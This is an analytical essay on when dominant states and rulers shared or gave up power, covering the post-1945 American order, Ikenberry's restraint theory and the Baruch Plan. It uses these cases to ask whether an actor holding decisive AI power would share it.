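# When dominant powers shared or gave up their advantage, and whether a holder of decisive AI power would

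## What counts as giving up an advantage, and why it matters for AI

Most rulers and states that gain the upper hand try to keep it, but a few have shared their power at its height, accepted limits on it or stepped down. George Washington resigned the command of a victorious army in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797. The United States ended the Second World War as the only country with atomic bombs, and within a year it had offered to put them under international control. Historians and political scientists disagree about why rulers and states do this. Their disagreement now matters in practice, because advanced AI might one day put a single company, government or person so far ahead of everyone else that nobody could overrule it. Nobody has ever held quite that position, so the nearest evidence on whether such an actor would share its power is the conduct of earlier rulers and states,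 though they still needed soldiers, taxpayers and allies.

### Why sharing would matter

The most obvious reason to care whether a holder of decisive AI power would share it is the danger of tyranny. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. But a well-meaning holder of such power could also do great damage by being the only one who decides. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue this in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go.

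MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, as they argued in an earlier essay, that only a narrow range of possible futures would achieve most of the value within reach. A future could be rich and peaceful and still miss most of that value, for instance if people created digital minds to serve them and designed those minds never to complain.

Humanity might hit so small a target if nearly everyone with power worked out what is truly valuable and wanted to bring it about. If that were likely, even a world dictator might be tolerable, since the dictator would eventually find out what is best and do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not believe this, though a surprising number of people who read drafts of their essay did. People today agree about health, wealth and autonomy partly because these help with almost any aim, and the agreement could dissolve once technology lets people pursue each aim to its limit.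 A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure would be very different from one designed to satisfy a person's preferences. Superintelligent advisers would not necessarily help, because people may not want advice that overturns their values, and politicians already tend to choose advisers who broadly share their outlook. More fundamentally, if moral truths exist independently of what people think, they will probably seem alien to most people, and those who learn them may not care to act on them. If no such truths exist, there is little reason to expect different people to reach the same conclusions when they reflect.

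The other way needs much less agreement. If only a minority arrives at the right values and wants to act on them, it could still get much of what it wants by trading with everyone else. The idea goes back to the philosopher Toby Ord, whose paper *Moral Trade* (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animal suffering, and her friend Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's moral views.

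The same logic could work on a far larger scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society in which most people want a comfortable, common-sense utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants to maximize total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy within reach. Each side would get a future close to the best it could hope for. Superintelligent AI might make such bargains easier by writing contracts that nobody could break and finding deals that human negotiators would miss.

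Concentrated power could close this route. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has the right values. Ord's account of bargaining suggests a further problem. In any trade, a party freely accepts only what it prefers to the default, meaning what would happen without a deal. An actor that can impose its will has a default close to the best outcome it could want. Other people would have little to offer that it could not take, so whether they got anything would depend largely on its goodwill.

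A holder of decisive AI power might not need much goodwill to do a lot of good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some moral views are easy to satisfy, and that a small fraction of all resources could give many of them a near-best future. The holder's willingness to share therefore matters a great deal on their account, because giving up very little could make an enormous difference to everyone else. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a later piece, adds a reason to spread power before everyone else has to depend on one holder's goodwill. Many people care a little about things like ending factory farming and rather more about private pleasures. Acting alone, each would spend on private pleasures, but all of them would be better off if they switched together to the shared cause. A sole ruler has no one to make that bargain with. Forethought tentatively concludes that it would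 be better to distribute power relatively widely.

None of this makes dispersed power safe. Trade yields little when both sides want ever more of the same resources. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill worries that very rich groups would come to want this once they had met their more modest needs. Powerful groups could also threaten one another. A group that cared nothing for animals could promise to torture them unless its neighbours gave it what it wanted. And 80,000 Hours grants that a single AI developer, without competitors, would have less reason to skimp on safety. MacAskill guesses that the future, if humanity survives, has an expected value of about 5 to 10 percent of what it could be, and he counts the prospect of trade among the reasons the figure is not lower. The argument behind this guess depends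 heavily on the premise of the narrow target. Someone who thinks that many different futures would be about equally good has less reason to fear a decent ruler, but just as much reason to fear a cruel one.

### Dominant, decisive and voluntary

A dominant actor is a state, group or person that nobody else in its setting can overrule or defeat at the time. A king may therefore be dominant at home and weak abroad, and a general who could take over a government may still be unable to beat a foreign navy.

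Decisive AI power, the extreme case, is a lead in AI so large that its holder could impose its will on the world and keep doing so. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he called the advantage that could produce such an order a decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* distinguishes dominating the world from being able to threaten it with destruction, which may be much easier.

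The American atomic monopoly shows why the distinction is useful. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale's series of posts on how AI might confer such an advantage, treats the early Cold War as a close analogue. For some years only the United States had both practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Senior officers argued for a preventive war, but the government never fought one, and Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people it would kill. From cases like this, pimpale concludes that an advantage should be defined as decisive only if its owner might plausibly use it. That is sensible for a study of weapons, but it would be a mistake here because the definition should not prejudge the question in dispute, which is whether the holder would use its power, share it or give it up.

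Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines such concentration as requiring three steps: AI enables a few actors to acquire great power; those actors use it to disempower most people; and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. An actor could stop after the first step, and the historical cases might help us judge whether any would.

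Decisive AI power may never exist. pimpale lists the main doubts: new weapons need physical experiments as well as intelligence, a victim might still be able to retaliate, and secrets leak. If several AI projects improve quickly at the same time, it's possible that none will get a large enough lead to be decisive.

"Voluntary" is the hardest of the terms to define. The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti, whom Bornschein quotes in a discussion of libertarianism, counts a choice as non-voluntary if a person makes it because she believes the alternatives are unacceptable. A dictator who resigns because rebels have reached the palace does not act voluntarily by this definition. But rulers almost always face some pressure, so requiring that there be none would leave almost nothing to study. A more workable standard is to call an act voluntary if the actor could have kept its advantage and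 borne the consequences. This makes voluntariness a matter of degree. A government that would have had to fight a civil war to stay in office acted less voluntarily than one that would have had to tolerate bad press.

### Four different acts

Writers on generosity by the powerful often group together acts that have little in common. For example, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, point out that much of the research on how dictators share power is about how they share money, jobs and favours. Many oil-rich states of the Arabian Peninsula give their citizens well-paid government posts in return for staying out of politics. The arrangement benefits citizens a good deal but gives them no way to stop the ruler from ending it. Meng and colleagues call this a pure spoils transfer.

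Sharing benefits here means giving others wealth or services while keeping control of the supply. It may be the easiest kind of generosity for a holder of decisive AI power. 80,000 Hours describes a possible future in which most people live better than the richest do today but have no political say, because the powerful have chosen to allow them prosperity without influence. That would be far better for them than poverty, but it would last only as long as the powerful chose to allow it.

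Self-binding means accepting rules or institutions that limit one's own later use of power, as when a ruler lets a court review his decrees. It faces what economists call a commitment problem, because a promise is hard to believe when the promiser will later be free, and tempted, to break it. Meng and colleagues find that nobody believes a ruler's promise to obey institutions when those institutions are weak. They also find that when institutions are strong, a small concession can grow until the ruler has given away more than he meant to, and a ruler who foresees this may refuse to make the first one.

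Handing over power goes further, because it gives others a say or a capability that the giver cannot easily take back. In the extreme case, the giver leaves altogether. Extending the vote is the standard example. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which Meng and colleagues discuss, a rich elite faces occasional threats of revolution. It can calm people with generous payments, but everyone knows that the payments will shrink when the threat passes. If the elite instead gives poor people the vote, they can set policy even when there is no threat, and the elite can undo this only through a costly coup. A ruler can also hand over weapons, for instance by letting former rebels keep their arms. That makes his promises more believable, but the rebels could use those arms to overthrow him. With AI, the comparable step might be to let other countries build and run their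 own systems; 80,000 Hours suggests data centres in democracies outside the United States for this reason. An account on someone else's system would be only a shared benefit, because the system's owner could switch it off.

Self-binding and handing over power overlap. A court binds a ruler only if it can stop him, and a court that can stop him has received some of his power.

Redistributing someone else's property is different from giving up one's own advantage. A government that takes land from landlords and sells it cheaply to tenants may do the tenants more good than any other act described here. This shows that the government was willing to spread wealth, but it is much weaker evidence that the government would have given up anything of its own.

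### Four questions to ask of each case

To judge a supposed act of restraint, we first have to establish what else the actor could have done, which is difficult. In Ord's example of two friends, Victoria has to trust that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul himself may not be sure. Similarly, a historian who credits a president with stepping down has to judge whether he could have stayed and what he would have lost by staying, and the president's letters may not show either.

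What the actor kept also matters. A ruler may give up an office and keep his fortune, his reputation and the loyalty of the army. A state may give up some freedom of action within an alliance it still leads. The more an actor keeps, the less we can infer from the act about what the actor would do if sharing meant losing its lead.

Generosity is stronger evidence of someone's motives when he bears the loss himself than when he passes it on to others. In a land reform, for example, the landlords bear the loss, and taxpayers fund foreign aid.

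Finally, it matters whether the actor could have taken back what it gave up. A government can stop a payment quickly, but undoing a constitution may take a coup, and nobody can recall a weapon design once it is published. This matters more for AI because an actor whose advantage kept growing might later be able to break promises with little harm to itself, even if breaking them was once too risky.

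The cases below differ on all four counts. In each, somebody gave something up or offered to, so the cases cannot show how common this is.

| Actor | Date | What it gave up | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | From 1945 | Some of its freedom to act alone, and money for allies | Self-binding, with shared benefits |
| United States (the Baruch Plan) | 1946 | Its monopoly of the atomic bomb, on conditions; the plan failed | An offer to hand over power |
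| Allied occupation in Japan; Kuomintang government in Taiwan | 1946–50; 1949–53 | Land that belonged mostly to landlords | Redistributing someone else's property |
| George Washington | 1783 and 1797 | Command of the army, then the presidency | Handing over power |
| King Juan Carlos of Spain | 1975–78 | Powers he had inherited from the dictator Francisco Franco | Handing over power |

The land reforms are the easiest of these cases to misdescribe, because in both Japan and Taiwan most of the people who gave up land had not made the decision to redistribute it. Japan's reform took place under the Allied occupation that followed its defeat in 1945. Taiwan's took place, with American support, under the Kuomintang, the Chinese nationalist party that had lost the mainland to the Communists.

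## Sharing as an investment: the American order after 1945

At the end of the Second World War the United States was by far the strongest country in the West. The European great powers were exhausted, and the United States could have tried to dictate to them or left them to their own quarrels, as it had after the First World War. Instead, between 1944 and 1951, it led the founding of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the United Nations and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. It also paid for part of Western Europe's recovery. In the best-known explanation of this restraint, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that the United States was making an investment, taking less than it could have at its peak in order to keep more later.

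### How restraint can pay

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) compares what the leading states did after the wars that ended in 1815, 1919 and 1945, and after the Cold War. He argues that a state that wins a major war gains a windfall of power. It can then dominate the other states, withdraw, or try to build an order that they accept willingly. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

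A victor has reason to restrain itself because its lead is usually greatest just after the war. Its rivals will rebuild, and if it has bullied them in the meantime, they will have good reason to combine against it. Bullying also takes money and troops. So the victor agrees to act through rules and institutions that restrict what it may do, and in return the weaker states accept its leadership and stop looking for ways to resist. Institutions are hard to replace once many countries depend on them, so the advantages the victor wrote into them can outlast its lead. Ikenberry calls this form of self-binding strategic restraint. He compares the result to a constitution, under which the losers of an election can accept defeat because the winner cannot use one victory to ruin them or to rule forever.

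An example with invented numbers shows when the bargain is worth making. Suppose a leading state and everyone else divide 100 units of benefit in each of two periods. Without binding rules, the leader can take 70 in the first period but only 40 in the second, because the others catch up, for a total of 110. Under binding rules, it would take 60 in each period, for a total of 120. The leader does better under the rules because it gives up 10 in the first period and gains 20 in the second.

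Now suppose the lead lasts and the leader could take 70 in both periods, but would lose 15 each time to the effort of coercion. It would net 110, still less than the 120 it would get by binding itself. But if the lead is permanent and coercion takes no resources, the leader would get 140 by dominating, 20 more than by binding itself.

| Situation | Leader without rules | Leader under rules | Others without rules | Others under rules |
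|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead shrinks | 70 + 40 = 110 | 120 | 30 + 60 = 90 | 80 |
| The lead lasts; coercion costs 15 a period | 55 + 55 = 110 | 120 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 80 |
| The lead lasts; coercion is free | 70 + 70 = 140 | 120 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 80 |

Why the others would agree is less obvious. If the lead is going to shrink, they get 90 by waiting and only 80 under the rules. Ikenberry acknowledges that weaker states might do better to hold out for a later deal if they expect the leader to decline. As long as the total is fixed, the others lose whatever the leader gains from the rules. They would agree only if they needed help badly in the first period, feared something worse than a poor share, or expected the rules to make the total larger. If steadier trade raised the total to 110 in each period and the leader still took 60, the others would get 100 in all and prefer the rules to waiting.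 Western Europe had all three reasons in the late 1940s. It was short of food and dollars, afraid that the Americans would leave, and likely to gain from reopened trade.

Agreement is easier when coercion uses up resources. In that case, domination wastes 30 units over the two periods, and both sides are better off avoiding that waste.

A leader whose advantage is shrinking bears the loss from sharing before it gets the benefit, so it has to trust that the others will keep to the rules once they are strong enough to break them. It also has to be patient, because if it values a unit in the second period at less than half a unit now, it will take its 70 now rather than share. Politicians who face an election every few years may well be that impatient.

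Ikenberry argues that a larger gap in power makes an institutional bargain more likely, because the leader has more restraint to offer and the weaker states have more to fear without it. Based on the arithmetic, this seems true only if people expect the gap to close or if the leader would lose a lot by exploiting it. A leader that had a permanent lead and lost nothing by exploiting it would have no reason to make the bargain, and this is the case closest to decisive AI power.

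### Why others might believe a democracy

The bargain is worth little if weaker states expect the leader to break it. Ikenberry (2005) argues in *Power and liberal order* that democracies can make such promises more credibly than other states. In his account, American foreign policy is made fairly openly, under the rule of law and with many people involved, so it gives allies few surprises. Foreign governments can also lobby and argue in Washington before decisions are made, opportunities he calls "voice opportunities". Agreements between democracies then lead to further ties, which make the existing order steadily harder to replace.

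He contrasts 1945 with 1815, when Britain was the leading power after Napoleon's defeat. The victors discussed a general guarantee of one another's security, but few of the states were democratic and nobody could rely on their promises. Tsar Alexander of Russia was especially hard to predict because his foreign policy was so personal and eccentric.

The settlement of 1919 fits the argument less well. Several of the victors were democracies, and President Woodrow Wilson proposed a League of Nations that would have bound them together. The United States never joined, because the Senate would not approve the treaty. Ikenberry blames the failure mainly on Wilson's stubbornness and missed opportunities. But the open political system that was supposed to make American promises believable also prevented the president from keeping one. In *Pushing Restraint* (2001), a review of Ikenberry's book,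 the British historian J.M. Roberts raises a similar doubt. He recalls that European statesmen in the nineteenth century often complained that British parliamentary governments could not commit their successors. Openness lets allies see a change of policy coming, but does not necessarily let them prevent it.

### What the United States gave and what it kept

The Marshall Plan was the most generous part of the postwar settlement. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Western European countries about $13 billion, mostly as grants, equal to roughly 5 percent of American economic output in 1948. The money was only a shared benefit, because Congress voted on the funds each year and could have stopped them.

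The institutions went further by giving other countries a formal say. In July 1944, at Bretton Woods, delegates from 44 countries designed the IMF, which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which lends for reconstruction and development. Votes in the IMF depended largely on how much each member paid in, and the United States began with about a third of them. Amending the founding agreement took four-fifths of the votes, so Washington could block any amendment. As other economies grew, the American share fell below a fifth, but by then the members had agreed to raise the threshold to 85 percent. The United States now has about 16.5 percent of the votes, which is still enough for a veto. It has kept an advantage it gained in 1944 even though the lead that produced it has shrunk, almost exactly as Ikenberry's theory describes.

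The dollar was at the centre of the system. Other members fixed their currencies to it, and the United States promised to sell gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce. The promise limited American policy somewhat, because issuing too many dollars risked losing gold. The system also gave the United States an unusual privilege, since foreigners would accept and hold its money. In August 1971, when the promise had become too expensive, President Richard Nixon suspended it without first consulting the IMF.

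The United States agreed to a United Nations Charter that restricts the use of force, but it also took one of the five permanent seats on the Security Council. Each permanent member has a veto, so the Council cannot order anyone to act against the United States without its consent. The United States could usually find enough votes to get its way during the Council's first 25 years, and it did not cast a veto until 1970.

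NATO, founded in 1949, committed the United States to treat an attack on any member as an attack on all. This was a large step for a country that had avoided permanent alliances in Europe. But the treaty lets each member take the action it "deems necessary", and the supreme commander in Europe has always been an American officer. American bases also benefited both sides. Soldiers stationed in Germany made it harder for Washington to stay out of a European war, which reassured the Germans, and they gave the United States military reach and influence. In 2024, almost eighty years after the occupations began, the United States still had about 35,000 troops in Germany and more than 50,000 in Japan.

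The United States gave away money and accepted procedures that sometimes slowed it, but it kept either a veto or command in nearly every institution that mattered. It never proposed to give up the basis of its strength, except in its failed offer to put the atomic bomb under international control. Ikenberry acknowledges that Washington tried to bind other states while leaving itself as free as possible, and that it was deeply ambivalent about permanent commitments. In East Asia it mostly made separate agreements with individual allies, which limited it less than NATO did.

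### Whether the Soviet threat explains it

Many scholars think the explanation is much simpler, and that the United States shared its advantage because it needed allies against the Soviet Union. The political scientist Glaser (2019) argues that balance-of-threat theory, on which states form alliances against whoever most threatens them, explains the cohesion of NATO very well. He therefore sees no need for a further theory about the leading state binding itself.

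The dates support him in part. Congress approved the Marshall Plan in 1948, a few weeks after the Communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and the members signed the NATO treaty during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. But the Bretton Woods conference and the UN Charter came before the Cold War, when Washington still hoped to work with Moscow. Ikenberry himself allows for both motives. He describes one bargain in which allies received protection and access to American markets in return for supporting the United States against the Soviet Union, and another in which they accepted American leadership in return for rules and a say. He concedes that without the Cold War the alliance would probably have been looser and might not have been formal.

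Roberts points out that in 1945 the United States had no answer to the Red Army's control of Eastern Europe, and American voters wanted their soldiers home. The country was dominant among its allies but not in the world. If it shared with them largely because it needed their help against a rival, the case is better evidence of how dependence can lead a state to share than of what a state with no rival would do.

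The end of the Cold War came closer to testing that. Ikenberry admits in *After Victory* that the Cold War years alone could not settle the matter, because the common enemy would have held the allies together anyway. The Soviet collapse in 1991 removed that enemy and left the United States without an equal. Neorealists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power among states, expected the alliances to weaken. The alliances did not weaken, and in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) credits the binding effect of the institutions.

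NATO's survival after the Cold War is good evidence that fear of Moscow was not the only thing behind the alliance, but weaker evidence that the rules restrained Washington. Some realists replied that the United States was by then so far ahead that opposing it would have been futile, and others that it was using its wealth to keep its allies content. Keeping up an alliance is also fairly easy when nobody threatens its members. In the terms of the example, the leader was still collecting its returns and had not yet been much tempted to leave.

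### Whether the rules bound Washington

Glaser's deeper objection is that a powerful state cannot effectively restrain its own use of force when enough is at stake. An institution has no army to stop its strongest member. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's work on how victors use restraint but, like Glaser, doubts that interlocking institutions limit a leading state's power.

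The gold promise illustrates their point. The United States kept it while it was easy to keep, and Nixon abandoned it in 1971. When Britain borrowed $3.75 billion from the United States in 1946, it had to agree to make the pound freely convertible into dollars within about a year. It did so in July 1947, but lost reserves so quickly that it gave up after five weeks. Both countries eventually broke their commitments, but Britain's was a condition set by Washington, and no country had been in a position to impose one on the United States.

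The rules did have some force. Even Glaser accepts that alliances and trade organizations are hard to build and replace, so in the short run a state has to choose between following the existing rules and breaking them. In the first period of the example, the leader would gain 10 by breaking the rules, and it will follow them if it would lose more than 10 by leaving. If the gain rises to 40, the same institution may fail. Institutions like NATO probably worked in roughly this way. They gave states more to lose by acting alone, which was enough to settle many ordinary disputes but could not guarantee anything in a crisis.

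Ikenberry could accept most of this, since he claims that institutions restrain power to some extent. But weaker states wanted protection against domination and abandonment, and those are the cases where the stakes are high. If Glaser is right, the Europeans were reassured mainly by their belief that the United States had an interest in defending them, and the treaties served more as a sign of that interest than as a constraint.

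### Whether anyone planned it

In *The Rules-Based International Order*, the Cold War historian Marc Trachtenberg (2025) disputes the historical claim on which the theory rests. He argues that American leaders did not set out during the war to build a liberal order. Franklin Roosevelt wanted the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China to act as "Four Policemen". In May 1942 he told Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, that every other country, including France, should disarm. If a country threatened the peace, the policemen would blockade it and, if that failed, bomb it. Harry Truman did not insist on a world of democracies either. In July 1945 he remarked that Europe would be Slav for a long time and that he did not think this was so bad.

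Trachtenberg also denies that the Western institutions themselves kept the peace. He credits an eventual understanding with the Soviet Union, in which each side respected the other's power and core interests. Roberts, who is more sympathetic to Ikenberry's aims, complains that about 170 pages are too few to cover four major settlements properly and that the history is highly selective. He notes, for instance, that rapid demobilization in 1919 dissolved American military power almost before the peace talks had begun, which makes it doubtful how far the country could lead.

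Some of this criticism does not apply to Ikenberry. He knows about Roosevelt's plan, as Trachtenberg acknowledges, and his later books describe the order as built in a rolling process, with less weight on a single moment of design. An arrangement can also turn out to be a good investment without anyone having planned it as one, but the case is then weaker evidence about motives. If American officials were mostly dealing with one emergency after another, they did not look ahead to their country's decline and choose restraint to prepare for it. Expecting another dominant actor to make that calculation would be risky, because the United States may never have made it.

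In his plan, Roosevelt was willing to share control of the world with three other powers, one of them a Communist dictatorship, and wanted to leave everyone else defenceless. He proposed to share with the states he thought too strong or too important to disarm.

### Ikenberry's replies and the test of 2025 and 2026

Ikenberry first had to defend the theory after 2001, when the United States was stronger than ever and George W. Bush invaded Iraq despite the opposition of several close allies. In his 2005 essay he granted that a country without a rival would be tempted to act alone or to rule through client states. He argued that this could not last, because it would cost too much and assumed more power than the United States had. He added that the United States would want good rules in place before China and India caught up, which is again the argument from a shrinking lead.

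In *Reflections on After victory*, Ikenberry (2019) reconsiders the book in light of the Iraq War, the rise of China, the debate over whether America had become an empire, and Donald Trump's first term as president. He describes Trump's policy as a radical assault on the postwar order rather than ordinary friction among allies. He also concedes that his earliest claims about continuity after the Cold War were too strong, but he keeps his broader position. In 2018 he had written that no grand ideological alternative to a liberal order existed, a claim that Trachtenberg rejects.

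Trump's second term has been a much harder test. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 he ordered it out of 66 more international bodies and agreements, including the main UN climate treaty. In April 2025 he announced tariffs on goods from almost every country, many of them far above the limits the United States had accepted in the World Trade Organization (WTO), the successor to the postwar trade agreement.

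Relations with the allies also changed. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, as Trachtenberg recounts, Vice President J.D. Vance told Europeans that he worried less about Russia or China than about Europe's retreat from its own values. Friedrich Merz, who soon became Germany's chancellor, spoke of an "epochal rupture" with the United States. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs to get Greenland from Denmark, but dropped the threat within days. The alliance was meant to reassure weaker members against American coercion, but it had not kept the United States from attempting it.

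American law restrained presidents somewhat better than the international rules did. In December 2023 Congress barred any president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorize them, although he announced new ones under another law the same day. The WTO could do much less, because its appeals body had been unable to hear cases since December 2019. Washington had blocked the appointment of new judges, and Joe Biden's administration continued to do so. The damage to the trade rules therefore began before 2025 and did not depend on one president. The better record of American law gives some support to Ikenberry, whose argument had always relied heavily on the American constitution. But these laws and courts protect allies only as far as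 American legislators and judges want them to.

The episode is also puzzling under the investment theory. The American share of the world economy is much smaller than in 1945, so the country should by now be in the example's second period, when the leader gets 60 under the rules and could take only 40 without them. It should therefore want to keep the rules. Trump evidently believes either that the United States can still take more by bargaining with each country separately or that the rules were giving it much less than their defenders claimed. He has long complained that allies and trading partners took advantage of the United States.

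A country may also differ from a person who invests, because the people who bear the losses from an open order may not be the ones who profit from it. A worker who lost a factory job to imports has little reason to care that the dollar is the world's main currency. If enough voters like him think the returns go to somebody else, a government can abandon the bargain even while the country as a whole gains from it.

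But the withdrawals were selective. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration wanted to expand American leadership in the IMF and the World Bank. That November the United States won the Security Council's endorsement of its plan for Gaza. Most of the bodies Trump chose to leave gave Washington no special vote, while in the IMF and the Security Council it can block decisions by itself. On the whole, the commitments that proved easiest to keep were those that had bound the United States least, though other things surely mattered too, including Trump's hostility to climate policy.

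## An offer made during a monopoly: the Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, told a new United Nations commission that the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had, provided that the world first accepted strict international control of atomic energy. No other country had the bomb. Unlike the institutions in Ikenberry's account, the plan would have ended the American monopoly for good if it had worked. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb three years later. Historians still disagree about whether the United States made the offer in good faith.

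### From Bohr's appeals to deadlock at the United Nations

Proposals to control the bomb began before it existed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating before an arms race began. He did not explain how control would work. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode and its lessons for AI, reports that Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt but had mainly made the president wonder whether he was a security risk.

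American officials changed their minds repeatedly over the next year. In December 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted a large concession, such as freer government inside the Soviet Union, in return for any atomic information. By September 1945 he had given up hope of that. He proposed instead that the Soviets refrain from building a bomb while the West shared the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promised not to use its own bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that his approaching retirement made the proposal easier, because he could hope for a legacy at little risk to himself.

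In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, with Soviet agreement. Dean Acheson, a State Department official, led a committee to prepare an American position. The committee relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, did the most to shape the consultants' ideas. The result, published in March, became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

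Mining uranium, refining it and running a reactor are much the same whether a country wants electricity or bombs, so an inspector would have to judge a government's intentions at every step. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a history written for Congress, explains that the consultants therefore did not trust inspection alone. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and thorium and to run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Governments could still operate safer reactors under licence. Violations would be easy to recognize, because a country that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever its purpose.

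The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no single country would hold all of them if the system collapsed. This went well beyond sharing benefits, because other countries could have seized the plants on their soil, and the United States could not easily have taken that capability back.

The scheme had technical weaknesses. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in material that would make it useless for bombs, but other scientists soon criticized the idea, and it never worked as hoped. Uranium also turned out to be much more common than people thought in 1946, which would have made the mines harder to control.

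President Harry Truman chose Baruch to present the American plan largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which might include atomic attack. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. He also insisted that the United States keep its bombs until the new system of control was working. In his speech, he told the delegates that they had to choose between "World Peace or World Destruction."

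Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order. He proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, with arrangements for control to follow. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Neither side conceded much. At the end of December the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and the commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached an impasse. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb.

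### How many bombs, and for how long

Few people outside a small circle knew how weak the American monopoly was. The government later declassified the figures below. Counts for the first months differ, partly because the army stored the bombs as separate components. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of bombs in January 1946 at about seven.

| Year | American bombs at the end of the year | What happened that year |
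|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | 9 | The Baruch Plan |
| 1947 | 13 | Second year of talks |
| 1948 | 50 | Impasse at the UN; Berlin blockade begins |
| 1949 | 170 | First Soviet test |

That same January, a committee of American war planners assumed the air force could use 196 bombs. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few bombs there were. Officials who thought of the bomb as a winning weapon therefore overestimated what they would lose by giving it up.

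They disagreed even more about how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime scientific research, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, expected the Soviet Union to need three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project, usually said 20, a figure Conant called "highly unsafe". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb just over four years after Hiroshima.

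Groves thought Soviet industry was too backward to build a bomb sooner. He was also trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that an Anglo-American trust already controlled 97 percent of world output. Because this effort was secret, few people could question the estimate based on it. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves.

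Bush and Conant favoured control partly because they expected the American lead to be short. If they were right, the United States would be trading an advantage it was about to lose for a chance to prevent an arms race. But it would be giving up two decades of superiority if Groves was right, and many officials who expected a long lead saw no hurry to compromise. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to a less favourable one, since they thought the United States would stay ahead for decades anyway.

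The estimates do not fully explain people's positions. Bush and Conant insisted as firmly as Groves that the United States should hand over its secrets only in stages. People's politics may also have shaped their forecasts, since anyone who wanted to keep the bomb had a motive to believe that nobody else could build one.

### Whether the United States meant it

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report was almost certainly a sincere offer. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that its drafters thought the plan could work and was the most realistic way to deal with the bomb. At the end of the process, an international body would have owned the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the United States would have had no atomic weapons. No foreign government could have forced the United States to propose this. Both Washington and Moscow would have lost the veto, and keeping the bombs until last was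 a reasonable precaution for a country that was sending its army home. By April 1946 nearly seven million soldiers had left the American army, while the Soviet Union still had enormous land forces in Europe.

A sceptic can accept all this about the consultants and still see Baruch's version as an offer to disarm everybody else first. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits, and later its plants, while the United States went on making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned what it wanted and then walked away. The United States and its friends also dominated the United Nations, so the Soviets could expect the international Authority to be American in practice. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite suggests that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. In *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026),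 the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis says people generally accepted at the time that the Soviets would not agree to Baruch's terms. Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

American behaviour elsewhere gave the Soviets further grounds for suspicion. In July 1946, during the talks, the United States exploded two of its few bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. On 1 August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act. It put atomic energy under civilian control but barred Americans from sharing information about it with foreign countries, even for industrial use, until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

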